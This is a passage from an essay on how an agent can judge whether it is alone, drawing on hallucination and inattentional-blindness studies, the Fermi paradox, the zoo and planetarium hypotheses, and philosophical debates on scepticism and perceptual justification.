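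As the tones became rarer, people should have stopped expecting them. Those with a psychotic illness were slower to notice the change, whether or not they heard voices, while voice hearers without an illness adjusted much as the healthy group did. Hearing voices was therefore linked to having strong expectations, but not to being slow to give them up.

Other researchers have mostly found the same link between everyday hallucinations and hearing tones that were not there. *Conditioned hallucinations and prior hyper-precision are state-sensitive markers of hallucination susceptibility* tested 249 people who hallucinated and 209 who did not, and found that the effect depended on how much a person had been hallucinating recently. *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations* (Martin, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested 447 people online and found that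 those more prone to hallucinations reported more absent tones, though the effect was small.

Researchers disagree more about which expectations matter. According to *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech*, some studies suggest that hallucination-prone people generally expect to hear speech in noise, and are not especially swayed by what an experimenter teaches them to expect. Some of the disagreement may depend on whether people learn an expectation in the laboratory, such as that a tone follows a checkerboard, or arrive with one, such as an inclination to hear speech in any noise.

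### Were our ancestors right to be jumpy?

Expectation also affects how people detect one another. In *I see moving people*, Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026) showed 74 people short animations of white dots on a black screen. In half of the animations, twelve of the dots moved like the joints of someone walking. In the other half, the same dots were scrambled. Between 24 and 192 extra moving dots made the walker harder to see. The researchers told one group that 75% of the animations contained a walker and the other group that 25% did.

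People who expected more walkers reported more of them, and the difference was largest when the display had the most extra dots. This is roughly consistent with Bayes' rule, since "yes" is a sensible answer if the evidence is poor and three in four animations contain a walker. The participants went wrong by believing the percentage the experimenters gave them, and expectation had no clear effect on the 26 people who guessed early on what the study was about. Szymanek and colleagues acknowledge that when the screen was very noisy, some people may just have answered according to that percentage.

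Expectation can produce misses in the same way. Someone who thinks that only a quarter of the animations contain a walker will say "no" to some that do. A guard who has found the building empty two hundred nights in a row may miss an intruder for the same reason.

*Religion and Morality* sets out a well-known theory that humans tend to err by perceiving agents that aren't there. The argument is that mistaking a predator for the wind was worse for our ancestors than mistaking the wind for a predator, so natural selection should have left us with a "hyperactive agency detection device" that sees agents whenever the evidence is unclear. Some psychologists of religion have used this theory to explain belief in ghosts and gods.

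As Szymanek and colleagues added dots to the picture, both groups became more inclined to say that there was no walker, so noise led to misses more than to false alarms. The theory predicts the opposite, that people should see more walkers as the picture gets worse. Belief in the supernatural didn't predict who would see walkers that were not there.

Earlier evidence about believers is mixed. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* describes several studies in which people with stronger supernatural beliefs saw more illusory human figures. But *Perceptual Biases in Relation to Paranormal and Conspiracy Beliefs* reports an experiment at a paranormal fair in which the sceptics showed a bias. They more often mistook an unclear face for a house, while the believers did no better than chance.

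The theory could still hold if the device only switches on in danger, since a student at a computer has nothing to fear. Martin and colleagues have some evidence on this, because half of their participants saw pictures of spiders with the tones and the other half saw flowers. The spider group didn't report more absent tones overall. People who were afraid of spiders seemed to report more absent tones early on but fewer later, as real tones became rarer, and generally anxious people reported fewer throughout. A looming stranger might have a different effect from a picture of a spider, but these results give little support to the idea that fear simply makes people detect too much.

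### The gorilla and the red line

In 1999 the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to watch a video and count how often the players passed a basketball. While they counted, a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the game. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* reports that 46% of viewers missed the woman or the gorilla. In an earlier experiment by Ulric Neisser and Robert Becklen, which used overlapping transparent videos, 79% missed a woman with an umbrella. Psychologists call this failure to notice something in plain view inattentional blindness, and it happens because the viewer's attention is elsewhere.

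These viewers were looking at people but not looking for an intruder. The guard on his rounds is looking for one, so he should do better than 46%, but perhaps not while he is struggling with a jammed lock. People who are searching can still miss things. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a driver who looks but misses a motorcycle at a junction, and of someone who can't find their keys on a cluttered desk.

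Until recently, researchers took people at their word when they said they had noticed nothing. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) tested such reports in five experiments with more than 25,000 people. In the first, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line appeared off to one side. Afterwards, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When the researchers told these people there had been a line and asked which side it was on, 63.6% answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

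In the third experiment, the researchers asked people how confident they were. Even the 204 who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing located the line better than chance as a group.

Nartker and colleagues also asked some people the same question when nothing extra had appeared, which earlier studies had not done. In their largest experiment, 8,069 people counted how often white squares bounced off the edges of a screen. For some of them, a brightly coloured shape also crossed the screen for five seconds. Of the people shown the shape, 29% said they had noticed nothing, while 7.2% of the others said they had noticed something. People were cautious about saying yes, perhaps because they doubted what they had seen or didn't want to admit that their attention had wandered from the counting.

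So some apparent misses are partly failures to report. But in the large experiment, people who denied seeing the shape could name its colour and form only a little better than chance, and couldn't reliably say which side it had been on. The result also applies to groups, not to any particular person. It would be worth asking the guard, "If somebody was in there, where were they?", but his answer would be weak evidence.

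What people notice depends heavily on what they are looking for. In the fourth experiment, participants counted the bounces of either black or white squares, and the unexpected shape was also black or white. 29% missed it when its colour matched the squares they were counting, compared with 87% when it didn't. The guard who knows exactly what to look for, such as the cleaner's trolley by the lift, may be very good at noticing that and worse at noticing everything else. If he is looking for a man in dark clothes, he could miss a child in a white coat.

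### Is "nobody" the safer report?

Solitary travellers and people in sensory deprivation err by reporting people who aren't there, rather than by missing people who are. This may seem to justify doubting someone in isolation who says "there is somebody here" but believing them when they say "there is nobody here".

People report imagined company more often than missed company because the first error is easier to discover. Shackleton could tell that there was no fourth man because nobody was there when he looked. A sailor who fails to notice a passing boat usually never finds out, so he has no story to tell. Misses come to light mainly when somebody else knows the truth, as an experimenter does. The lack of anecdotes about missed company is therefore almost no evidence that isolated people rarely make this error.

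When researchers have counted both false alarms and misses, reports of noticing nothing have been weaker evidence than reports of noticing something. In the large experiment by Nartker and colleagues, people were about ten times as likely to say they had noticed something when a shape was present as when it was absent, but only about three times as likely to say they had noticed nothing when it was absent as when it was present. The figures don't transfer directly to a guard on patrol, because the participants were busy counting, but they show that people can raise few false alarms and still be unreliable when they report nothing.

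Isolation could make a report that nobody is there more or less trustworthy, depending on why it causes false alarms. It might make people readier to say that someone is there without making them worse at telling a person from a shadow. They would then miss fewer people, so their reports that nobody is there would deserve more trust. Or it might make them worse at telling the two apart, which would cause both more false alarms and more misses. The table applies these two possibilities to the figures from the large experiment, using the same standard model of detection as Nartker and colleagues. The last two rows are hypothetical.

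| | False alarms | Misses | Likelihood ratio of "nobody" |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 7% | 29% | about 3 |
| Readier to say yes | 29% | 7% | about 10 |
| Half as good at telling the difference | 17% | 48% | about 1.7 |

False alarms increase in both hypothetical rows. So even if isolated people do imagine company more often, we can't tell from that alone whether to trust them more or less when they say no one is there.

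The voice hearers whom Powers and colleagues tested were readier to report a tone and worse at telling tones from noise. A white-out or a dark corridor is probably more like the noisy screens that Szymanek and colleagues used, which made people miss walkers. That is a reason to be careful with a report that nobody is there when the person making it could hardly see.

None of these experiments measured how often people in isolation miss someone who is really there. A researcher could measure this by leaving volunteers alone in a dim, quiet room for several hours and having a colleague quietly enter in half of the sessions.

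## What if someone may be hiding from the agent?

The frozen monitor misled the guard by accident, but a thief could produce the same picture on purpose by feeding the monitor an old recording of an empty lobby. The guard couldn't tell the two apart by looking, yet a faked picture would be evidence that he isn't alone, while an accidental freeze wouldn't be.

### A deceiver is company

A deception requires another mind and a malfunction doesn't, which affects how confident an agent can be of being alone.

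Suppose the guard sees an empty lobby on the monitor and thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the picture is false. If the picture is true, the lobby is empty. If only a broken cable could make it false, a false picture would leave him with his prior that the lobby is empty. If that prior is 0.9, his credence is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.99. If only a thief in the lobby could make the picture false, his credence is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.9. His credence that he is alone cannot exceed one minus his credence that somebody in the lobby is deceiving him.

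A deceiver hiding elsewhere doesn't make an agent wrong about being alone in a particular place. If a prankster played the recording from a van outside an empty lobby, the guard would be right that nobody else was there. But a prankster anywhere would disprove the claim that no other mind exists. A deceiver who faked a whole sky would also disprove the claim that no other beings like us exist in the universe, if "like us" means having technology, because faking a sky would require it.

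The exception is a deceiver who set up the illusion and no longer exists, and so no longer counts as company. A former guard could have rigged the monitor to replay an empty lobby so that he could sleep on duty, and the recording might keep playing for years after his death. Such an illusion has to hold up under new tests without its maker's help, and a recording does this badly. Machinery that could pass every new test might itself count as another mind.

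### Why looking again may not help

A deceiver can react to the guard's checks, unlike a broken monitor. If a colleague waved at the lobby camera to test whether the picture was frozen, a thief who controlled the picture could paste the colleague in. The thief could also add an occasional shadow, which a frozen picture wouldn't show. If the guard trusts the door badge records more than the monitor, the thief will tamper with those records first.

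The guard could make up for a broken monitor by listening at the door, but a capable deceiver can affect every channel at once. The ceiling of 1/*e* on the likelihood ratio then applies to all of the guard's checks together, and *e* includes the chance that anyone present would hide successfully.

Kipping and Wright (2023), in *Deconstructing Alien Hunting*, imagine an experimenter searching for alien life who starts by treating every possible fraction of inhabited targets as equally likely. If the experimenter examines one target and detects nothing, the odds that life exists on any such target are multiplied by 1 − *T*/2, where *T* is the probability of detecting life that is there. A perfect detector halves the odds after one failure and cuts them to a tenth after nine in a row. If *T* is zero, the odds don't change, however many targets the experimenter examines. Kipping and Wright call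 such an experiment "impotent". They see no obvious limit to how well aliens might evade a search, so a search for aliens who want to hide could be impotent without the searchers knowing it.

### Motive, cost and surprise

The guard can still consider who might want to deceive him. A thief has a reason to hide, unlike an accountant working late. At eleven on a Tuesday morning, when fifty people should be at their desks, all fifty would have to hide at once to deceive him, and it is hard to think why they would.

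A check is also good evidence if faking its result would take a deceiver more effort than the deception is worth. Anyone with a laptop might loop one camera's footage. Fooling a guard who walks through the lobby takes a good hiding place, and fooling one who brings a dog is harder still.

Unpredictable checks help when the deceiver has to prepare in advance. A thief who knows which of ten rooms a guard always visits can hide in another one, and a thousand patrols will miss him. If the guard instead rolls a ten-sided die to choose a room for each visit and the thief stays put, each visit has a one-in-ten chance of finding him, and the chance that twenty visits all miss him is about 0.12. The die makes the guard's errors independent again. This doesn't work if the thief can see the die and move quietly to another room.

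### Where is everybody?

Humanity is in much the same position when it looks at the sky. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where is everybody?" Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, sets out the reasoning that has since developed around this question. Planets are common, and the laws that allowed life to begin on Earth hold everywhere. Life appeared early in Earth's history and took about four billion years to produce technology, but the average rocky planet in our galaxy is about seven billion years old. If life is common and usually takes as long as it did here, many civilisations should have a head start of billions of years on us.

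They would also have had time to travel. A ship moving at a hundredth of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in ten million years, about a thousandth of the galaxy's age. Yet nobody seems to have settled on Earth or left anything in the solar system. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that others are out there and the apparent emptiness of the sky.

Astronomers often express the expectation with the Drake equation, which estimates the number *N* of detectable civilisations in the galaxy:

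*N* = *R*\* × *f*p × *n*e × *f*l × *f*i × *f*c × *L*

The factors are the number of stars that form each year, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each such star, the fractions of those planets that develop life, intelligence and detectable technology, and the number of years a civilisation stays detectable.

Crawford tries an optimistic version in which the first six factors multiply to one and *L* is 1,000 years. About 1,000 civilisations would exist now, or one for every hundred million stars. The nearest would probably be several thousand light years away, where radio searches could easily miss it. But one new civilisation a year adds up to about ten billion over the history of the galaxy, and any of them could have visited. Radio silence is therefore weak evidence that we are alone, much weaker than the lack of any sign of a visit. Crawford wants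 people to search the Moon and planets for old artefacts, because hardly anyone has looked.

### Fifty-two per cent

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor in the Drake equation. In their made-up example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilisation, and all we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

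But we don't know that every factor is 0.1. If a computer repeatedly draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy comes out empty 21.45% of the time. Sometimes several factors are small together, which makes their product tiny, and a calculation that uses only best guesses leaves these cases out.

Sandberg and colleagues then did this with the real equation. They first drew each factor at random from other researchers' published estimates, which gave a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. When they used their own judgement of what scientists know about each factor, the figures rose to 52% and 38%. The average number of civilisations was still 27 million, because a few very crowded galaxies raised it, but the median was 0.32.

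They had not yet counted the silence. The table shows what happens when they do, depending on which failure to find anyone they include.

| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation around 1,000 stars studied | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilisation using most of the starlight of its galaxy, in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
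| No interstellar settlement has reached us | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row depends on assumptions about how readily civilisations spread, so 99.6% is too high for anyone who doubts that they spread at all.

The numbers in the first row come mostly from uncertainty about how life begins. Sandberg and colleagues let the rate vary so widely that one standard deviation covers 50 powers of ten. Even when they set every other factor to the most optimistic published value, they got 41% for the galaxy and 32% for the observable universe. If chemists showed that life starts easily, these numbers would change a great deal.

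Life began early on Earth, which looks like evidence that it starts easily, and Crawford lists this among the reasons to expect company. Sandberg and colleagues give it less weight, citing an argument by Brandon Carter and William McCrea. Observers need time to evolve, so they may be likely to find that life began early on their own planet even if life rarely begins. Sandberg and colleagues also don't weight their percentages towards worlds with more observers, as the Self-Indication Assumption would.

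According to *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), Kipping and Lewis argued in 2025 that the universe is probably either crowded or empty, because anything in between would need a delicate balance. If so, the absence of any signs of others suggests that it is empty, unless its many inhabitants are hiding.

### The zoo

*The Zoo Hypothesis* (Ball, 1973) proposes that intelligent life may be almost everywhere and may have set our region aside as a wilderness area or zoo. *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment* (Nielsen, 2015) quotes Ball's prediction that we shall never find the others "because they do not want to be found" and have the technology to make sure of it. An alien broadcast would refute the hypothesis, but no amount of silence could prove it. IFLScience's *The Laboratory Hypothesis* reports that Ball himself called the idea "falsifiable, but not, in principle, confirmable".

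Sandberg and colleagues treat concealment as a systematic failure of the search. If astronomers sometimes overlook a signal by accident, they can make up for it by observing more stars, but this doesn't help if everybody is hiding. Their 52% gives a way to see how much difference hiding could make. Let *c* be the chance that, if there are others in the galaxy, all of them are hiding from us. Suppose also that anyone who wasn't hiding would have reached us by now. After the silence, the credence that we are alone in the galaxy is

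0.52 ÷ (0.52 + 0.48 × *c*)

If *c* is 0.1, the credence that we are alone is about 0.92. If *c* is 0.5, it is 0.68. If we are certain that any others would hide, the silence has no effect and the credence stays at 0.52. So even the most suspicious astronomer who starts from these figures should think we are slightly more likely than not to be alone.

People often object that a hypothesis which predicts silence whatever happens gains nothing from silence, and this is nearly right. Silence does raise the credence in the zoo hypothesis, that others exist but are hiding, because it rules out civilisations that don't hide. With *c* at 0.1, that credence rises from 0.048 to about 0.08. But an empty galaxy predicts silence just as well, so the credence in it rises by the same factor and remains about eleven times as high.

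How large *c* should be depends on whether everyone would cooperate. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) classes the zoo hypothesis as a "solipsist" solution and notes that it needs a uniform policy among advanced civilisations. If each of Crawford's optimistic 1,000 civilisations independently had a 99% chance of following the policy, the chance of all of them following it would be about 1 in 23,000. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) likewise says that a single discordant civilisation is enough to end our isolation.

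Ball's answer, reported in IFLScience's *The Zoo Hypothesis*, is that only the most advanced civilisations matter, since they control the others. The choices would then not be independent, so the sum would no longer apply. But *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011) finds that one civilisation could impose its rule on the whole galaxy only if it, or another early one, lasted for an extremely long time. Otherwise several powers would share the galaxy, and one that favoured contact could break the silence. A keeper would also have to warn other travellers away from the zoo, and contributors to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, think this would make the keeper harder to hide.

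The keepers' motive for hiding is also doubtful. *Oumuamua Is Not a Probe Sent to our Solar System* (2021) asks whom they would have been hiding from before there were humans. They would have had a very long time to send probes to study life on Earth, with no reason to disguise them. The probes would already have been in plain sight when people began using telescopes a few hundred years ago. A defender could say that the keepers wanted to preserve a wilderness and never landed anything. That would explain why Earth is untouched, but it wouldn't explain why there are no signals from elsewhere.

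Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024), in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations*, nevertheless conclude that the answer is "the Zoo Hypothesis or nothing", where "nothing" means that civilisations are extremely rare or absent. Crawford now leans towards the second option, because it also seems implausible that many independent civilisations would all maintain a zoo.

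Others think there are more than two options. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) describes possible galaxies with eight parameters and looks for combinations in which the chance of contact is at most 5%. It finds a great many, spread across most of the range of most parameters. In these galaxies, civilisations tend not to last long, and intelligent life often takes more than a billion years to appear. In some, civilisations miss each other without anyone hiding. The survey doesn't estimate how probable each combination is, but it weakens the case for treating concealment as the only alternative to being alone. *A Less Terrifying Universe* (2025) argues more generally that the most mundane physically feasible explanation is the most likely to be correct, which would make the zoo hypothesis one of the less likely explanations.

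### Dust that nobody can sweep up

Crawford proposes searching lunar soil for micron-sized specks of unusual alloys, a test that even a skilled hider might fail. Any civilisation that works in space produces debris, and starlight would push the smallest specks out into the galaxy. Some would drift into our solar system. Researchers call these specks Arkhipov particles, after the man who first suggested looking for debris. Keepers who could silence every radio might be unable to stop this dust.

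Finding such a speck would show that someone else once had technology, but not that they still exist or are hiding. Finding none in enough soil would lower the maximum number of spacefaring civilisations that could ever have existed, including secretive ones. In Kipping and Wright's terms, *T* would be above zero.

Living planets would also be hard to hide. Crawford says that if telescopes found many planets rich in life but none with technology, we might suspect that someone was concealing the technology. But the finding would be ambiguous, because technology might rarely evolve even on a planet full of life.

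Sending a message is another possible test. If the keepers are waiting for us to speak first, they might reply, and we would know we are not alone. Getting no reply would count against keepers of that sort, but not against keepers who had decided never to answer.

### What would a fake sky cost?

Under the zoo hypothesis, aliens only have to stay out of sight, but Baxter (2001), in *The Planetarium Hypothesis*, imagines that they also fake the sky we see. We might be living in an artificial universe, something like a virtual-reality planetarium, built to make the real one look empty. Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox VII* suggests that the builders' motive is to protect us, themselves or other species from the dangers of contact.

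Storing and processing information takes energy, so a deceiver's energy supply limits how large a perfect illusion can be. Baxter estimated these limits, and *Paragon*, Susan Stepney's notes on a 2001 science-fiction convention where he spoke, records them. An AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

| Energy the deceiver controls | Radius of the largest perfect illusion |
|---|---|
| A planet's | 100 km |
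| A star's | 6,000 km |
| A galaxy's | 100 AU |
| The universe's | 100 light years |

The first illusion is small enough to leave on a long train journey, and the second is slightly too small to contain the Earth. The third extends well beyond Neptune, which is 30 AU from the Sun, so Baxter thought that a civilisation with the energy of a galaxy could perfectly simulate the world we live in now. But if humans settled a region about 100 light years across and stayed in touch, no conceivable machine could keep up the illusion. The illusion takes more energy to maintain as the agent explores, so an agent who suspects it is being deceived in this way should try to go further. Baxter suggested looking for flaws at the edge, where the illusion would be hardest to maintain.

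Since that talk, both Voyager spacecraft have passed 100 AU from the Sun. This doesn't show that the sky is real, because a deceiver could fool us about Voyager by faking only a faint radio signal rather than everything within 100 AU.

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, calculates much higher requirements. Simulating the observable universe down to the smallest meaningful length would take about 10³⁰ times as much energy as it contains. Simulating only the Earth in that detail would take all the energy stored in the mass of a typical globular cluster, a dense ball of stars. Vazza also considers a coarser simulation of the Earth, just detailed enough to match what physicists observe when high-energy neutrinos pass through the planet. The Sun gives off enough energy in two minutes to set it up, but simulating one second would take more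 than a million years even on a black hole, the fastest computer that physics allows.

These figures count strongly against a deceiver who simulates the whole Earth at the level of neutrinos, but much less against one who simulates less. Physicists observe neutrinos only through the readings of a few detectors, which a deceiver could fake. Baxter considered illusions that are perfect only where someone is looking, which would need less computing but give us more chances to catch a mistake. In a footnote, Vazza allows that false data to keep astronomers busy would take only a modest extra effort. Faking an empty sky around a real Earth could take few resources, at least until people started travelling to other stars.

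*On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011) calls untestable forms of the zoo hypothesis a distraction, and says that if we lived in a planetarium, we would have almost no chance of discovering its builders. Ignoring such hypotheses is sensible when planning a search, but an agent deciding what to believe can't give a hypothesis zero credence just because no search could test it.

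Estimates of the resources a deceiver would need also assume that the deceiver lives under the same physics as we do. Vazza rules out only simulations run from a universe like ours, and finds that a universe with very different physical constants might be able to run one. Baxter raised the same doubt about his own figures, which depend on Boltzmann's constant, the constant that relates temperature to energy. If the builders of a planetarium around us have faked the value we measure, they could do far more than he calculated. This doubt doesn't apply to a thief trying to fool a guard, because the thief's laptop has to obey the same physics as the guard's monitor.

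## Why trust one's own senses, and when does suspicion defeat that trust?

Any check on the senses relies on the senses at some point. The guard can check his monitor by opening the lobby door and looking, but then he relies on his eyes. If he doubts his eyes, he can visit an optician, but he has to read the optician's report with the same eyes, or rely on his ears while a friend reads it to him.

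The philosopher Crispin Wright uses the eye test as an example in his half of *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies, 2004), and he thinks the problem affects every inquiry. Someone who counts the books on a shelf and gets 26 has assumed that their eyes and memory were working and that no book vanished during the count. They could investigate any of these assumptions, but only by making others. A good track record doesn't help, because checking the record and remembering the result also depend on someone's senses and memory.

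An agent can't use its senses without self-trust, which means relying on its own faculties without independent proof that they are reliable. Philosophers disagree about what makes self-trust reasonable and what should make an agent give it up. An agent that sees nobody and has some reason to wonder why needs an answer to both questions.

### The dream and the demon

René Descartes gave the two classic arguments against trusting the senses in his *Meditations* of 1641. He seemed to be sitting by the fire in his dressing gown, but he had often dreamed of doing so while undressed in bed, and he could find no sure sign to tell waking from dreaming. He then imagined a demon powerful and cunning enough to make the sky, the earth and his own hands illusions.

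Suppose that a traveller gets off a late train, looks along both platforms and sees nobody. She wonders whether she is dreaming, and pinches herself. Wright's version of the dream argument explains why the pinch doesn't help:

1. Whether she is dreaming is a matter of fact, so evidence that she is awake would have to come from some test, such as the pinch.
2. A test is no better evidence than her independent reasons for thinking that she carried it out properly. If she measures a desk, her result is only as good as her reasons to trust the tape measure.
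3. If she is dreaming, she only dreamed the pinch.
4. The pinch is therefore evidence that she is awake only if she already has reason to think so.

The demon argument is usually about knowledge. In the form given by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Skepticism*, it says that she can't know that she is not in some such scenario, and that if she doesn't know this, she doesn't know very much. Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, thinks a sceptic about justified belief needs a better argument. Even if the traveller can't know that there is no demon, it seems reasonable for her to assume so. James Pryor therefore builds a stronger version:

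- Any justification she has for thinking that no demon is deceiving her comes partly from what she perceives.
- Her perceptions justify her beliefs only if she already has some justification, from another source, for thinking that no demon is deceiving her.
- So her perceptions don't justify any of her beliefs.

Pryor notes that a dream, unlike a demon's illusion, can be true. The traveller might fall asleep on a bench in an empty station and dream that it is empty. She would be right by luck, like Bill with his blind spot.

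As Wright points out, the dream argument shows at most that the traveller can't get *evidence* that she is awake. She could still have a right to assume she is awake, unless every such right comes from evidence.

### Seeing a hand and seeing nobody

Pryor rejects the second step of the argument he built. On his view, which he calls dogmatism, someone who seems to see a hand thereby has some justification for believing there is a hand, without first needing a reason to think their eyes work. This justification is "prima facie", meaning it is enough unless further evidence defeats it.

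Pryor's main reason for this view is that it is the natural thing to say. If someone asks why you believe there are hands in front of you, you answer that you can see them, without adding a premise about your eyesight. He thinks philosophers gave up this view too quickly because they confused it with the much stronger claim that perception can't be wrong. He only wants to show that people who already trust their senses can reject the sceptic's argument, not to convert the sceptic.

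Even if Pryor's dogmatism is right, the belief that someone is there can rest on experience more directly than the belief that nobody is. Pryor applies dogmatism to beliefs such as "there is a light ahead" or "there is something solid here", but not to the belief that a certain car is a Honda Accord, which experience doesn't seem to justify by itself. The traveller's belief that nobody is in the station is more like the belief about the Honda. Her experience may justify believing that there is a bench and some bare concrete, and perhaps that nothing on the platform looks like a person. Like the guard, she also needs a reason to think she would have noticed anyone in the station before she can conclude that nobody is there.

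### White's objection

In *Problems for Dogmatism* (2006), Roger White argues that an experience can't justify a belief unless the person has independent justification for rejecting the deceptive alternatives. One of his arguments uses probability.

Let *E* be the fact that the station looks empty to the traveller. Let *D* be the hypothesis that somebody is there but a trick or a fault makes the station look empty. If *D* is true, *E* is certain. By Bayes' rule,

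P(*D* given *E*) = P(*D*) × 1 ÷ P(*E*)

Since P(*E*) can't exceed 1, her credence in *D* after looking is at least as high as before. It goes up if she gave *D* any credence and wasn't already certain that the station would look empty.

Like the guard who suspected a thief, she can't be more confident that the station is empty than one minus her credence in *D*. If she ends up 0.95 confident that it is, then before she looked she must have been at least 0.95 confident that *D* was false. Her experience can't have given her that confidence, because it could only have reduced it.

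*A Puzzle for Dogmatism* gives the example of a table that is equally likely to be red or white, in a room where the light is red one time in three. A white table looks red in red light. Before anyone looks, the probability that the table is white and the light is red is 1/6. When the table looks red, this rises to 1/4, and the probability that the table really is red rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Both probabilities rise because the experience rules out a white table in white light. In the same way, the empty lobby made the guard more suspicious of his monitor.

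Jehle and Weatherson (2012) note in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty* that the objection to Pryor also applies to some reliabilists. These reliabilists hold that looking can justify a belief without any earlier reason to trust one's eyes, as long as one's eyes are reliable.

A dogmatist can accept the arithmetic but deny that it has any bearing on where justification comes from. The traveller may need a high credence that *D* is false before she looks, but what she sees might justify her belief without depending on that credence. This reply is consistent, but it gives up much of dogmatism's appeal, which was that she could start by looking. If her beliefs come in degrees, she has to start with some credence that she is being deceived, and no experience that the deception would have produced can lower it.

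### An unearned right

Wright's answer is that she may start with a low credence in deception without having earned it. He calls this kind of right an entitlement. A person inquiring into something is entitled to trust an assumption that the inquiry depends on if two conditions hold:

- They have no sufficient reason to believe that the assumption is false.
- Any attempt to justify it would depend on further assumptions that are no more secure, and so on without end.

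The assumption "My eyes are working now" ordinarily meets both conditions. Wright compares relying on it to riding a bicycle, where the rider risks a fault in the steering or the road surface. If people had to check every assumption before using it, they would also have to check the assumptions behind each check, and no inquiry could finish.

Wright insists that this is an entitlement to *trust* one's eyes, not just to act as if they worked. In his contrasting example, Robinson Crusoe may treat the unfamiliar fruit on his island as edible without being convinced that it is. Someone who was neutral about whether her eyes worked couldn't sincerely believe what they showed her.

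One objection is that this would entitle anyone to assume anything. Wright considers a gambler who picks racehorses by rolling dice and assumes that the method works. The gambler isn't entitled to that assumption, because anyone can test the method against race results, and the test relies on much more secure assumptions. A supposed faculty that no other method could check is harder to exclude. Wright responds that people may be entitled to trust a faculty but not to assume a particular theory of what it detects.

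For a similar reason, he doesn't think this kind of entitlement covers the existence of other minds. The problem there is that we have no idea how to begin justifying the assumption, not that each check would require another. So the traveller may be entitled to trust her eyes about whether anyone is on the platform, but that doesn't entitle her to assume that anyone has a mind.

Wright regards his view as a rival to Pryor's. In *The Perils of Dogmatism* (2007), he says that if Pryor's kind of answer worked against every form of scepticism, entitlement would be unnecessary. He returns to entitlement in *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)* (2014), which opens with Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that for a door to turn, the hinges must stay put.

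Critics have raised two problems, which they call alchemy and leaching. *On Epistemic Alchemy* argues that Wright makes it too easy to turn a mere entitlement into a justified belief. The traveller trusts her eyes without evidence, sees that the station is empty, and infers that no trick is hiding a crowd from her. She now seems to have evidence against the trick, although she has learned nothing about tricks. *Entitlement leaching and counter closure* describes leaching as the problem that the risk of accepting an assumption without evidence may spread to the ordinary beliefs that depend on it.

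White's calculation helps with both problems, alchemy and leaching. Looking at the station can't lower the traveller's credence that a trick is hiding a crowd, so the alchemy doesn't work on credences. The leaching does occur, because whatever chance she gives to the trick limits how confident she can be that the station is empty. She might be entitled to treat this chance as small, but that doesn't remove it from the calculation.

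### Better evidence for those who see truly

White's argument assumes that the traveller's evidence is how the station looks. Timothy Williamson denies this in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), arguing that a person's evidence is everything they know. If the traveller's eyes are working and she sees that the station is empty, she knows that it is empty, and this fact is part of her evidence. A traveller who hallucinates an empty station when it is crowded knows only that it looks empty, so she has worse evidence, even though the two travellers can't tell their situations apart.

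Views like this are called externalist, because they make what a person is justified in believing depend partly on facts the person may be unable to detect. If Williamson is right, the ceiling of 1/*e* from the earlier calculations doesn't apply to someone whose perception is accurate, because the fact that the station is empty excludes every hypothesis on which somebody is there, including White's *D*.

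The weakness of this answer is that the hallucinating traveller will also think she sees an empty station. If she and the traveller who sees accurately both try to believe what their evidence supports, one will succeed and the other will fail without noticing. Williamson accepts this because he thinks people are not always in a position to know what their evidence is, and that no rule for forming beliefs can avoid the problem. He may be right about what evidence is, but an agent asking whether its perceptions are accurate can't use a rule of believing them if they are accurate.

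Fred Dretske, another externalist, held that a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not have held it had it been false. This condition suits beliefs about absence well. For the traveller, the test is whether she would still have thought the station was empty if somebody had been there, which is close to asking what her miss rate is. She passes if anyone there would have been an ordinary passenger in plain sight.

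Dretske's condition has an odd result, however. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that a zoo visitor could know that the animals in a pen were zebras without knowing that they were not mules disguised as zebras. Similarly, the traveller could know that the station was empty without knowing that no expert hider was crouching under the stairs. But if the station is empty, nobody is under the stairs, and it is hard to believe that she could know the first and be unable to infer the second.

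### Other people as a check

Richard Foley, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), thinks that no argument can remove the need for a leap of faith in one's own faculties. But he doesn't think people should trust every opinion they have. In his account, people are rational when their opinions would survive their own most searching criticism.

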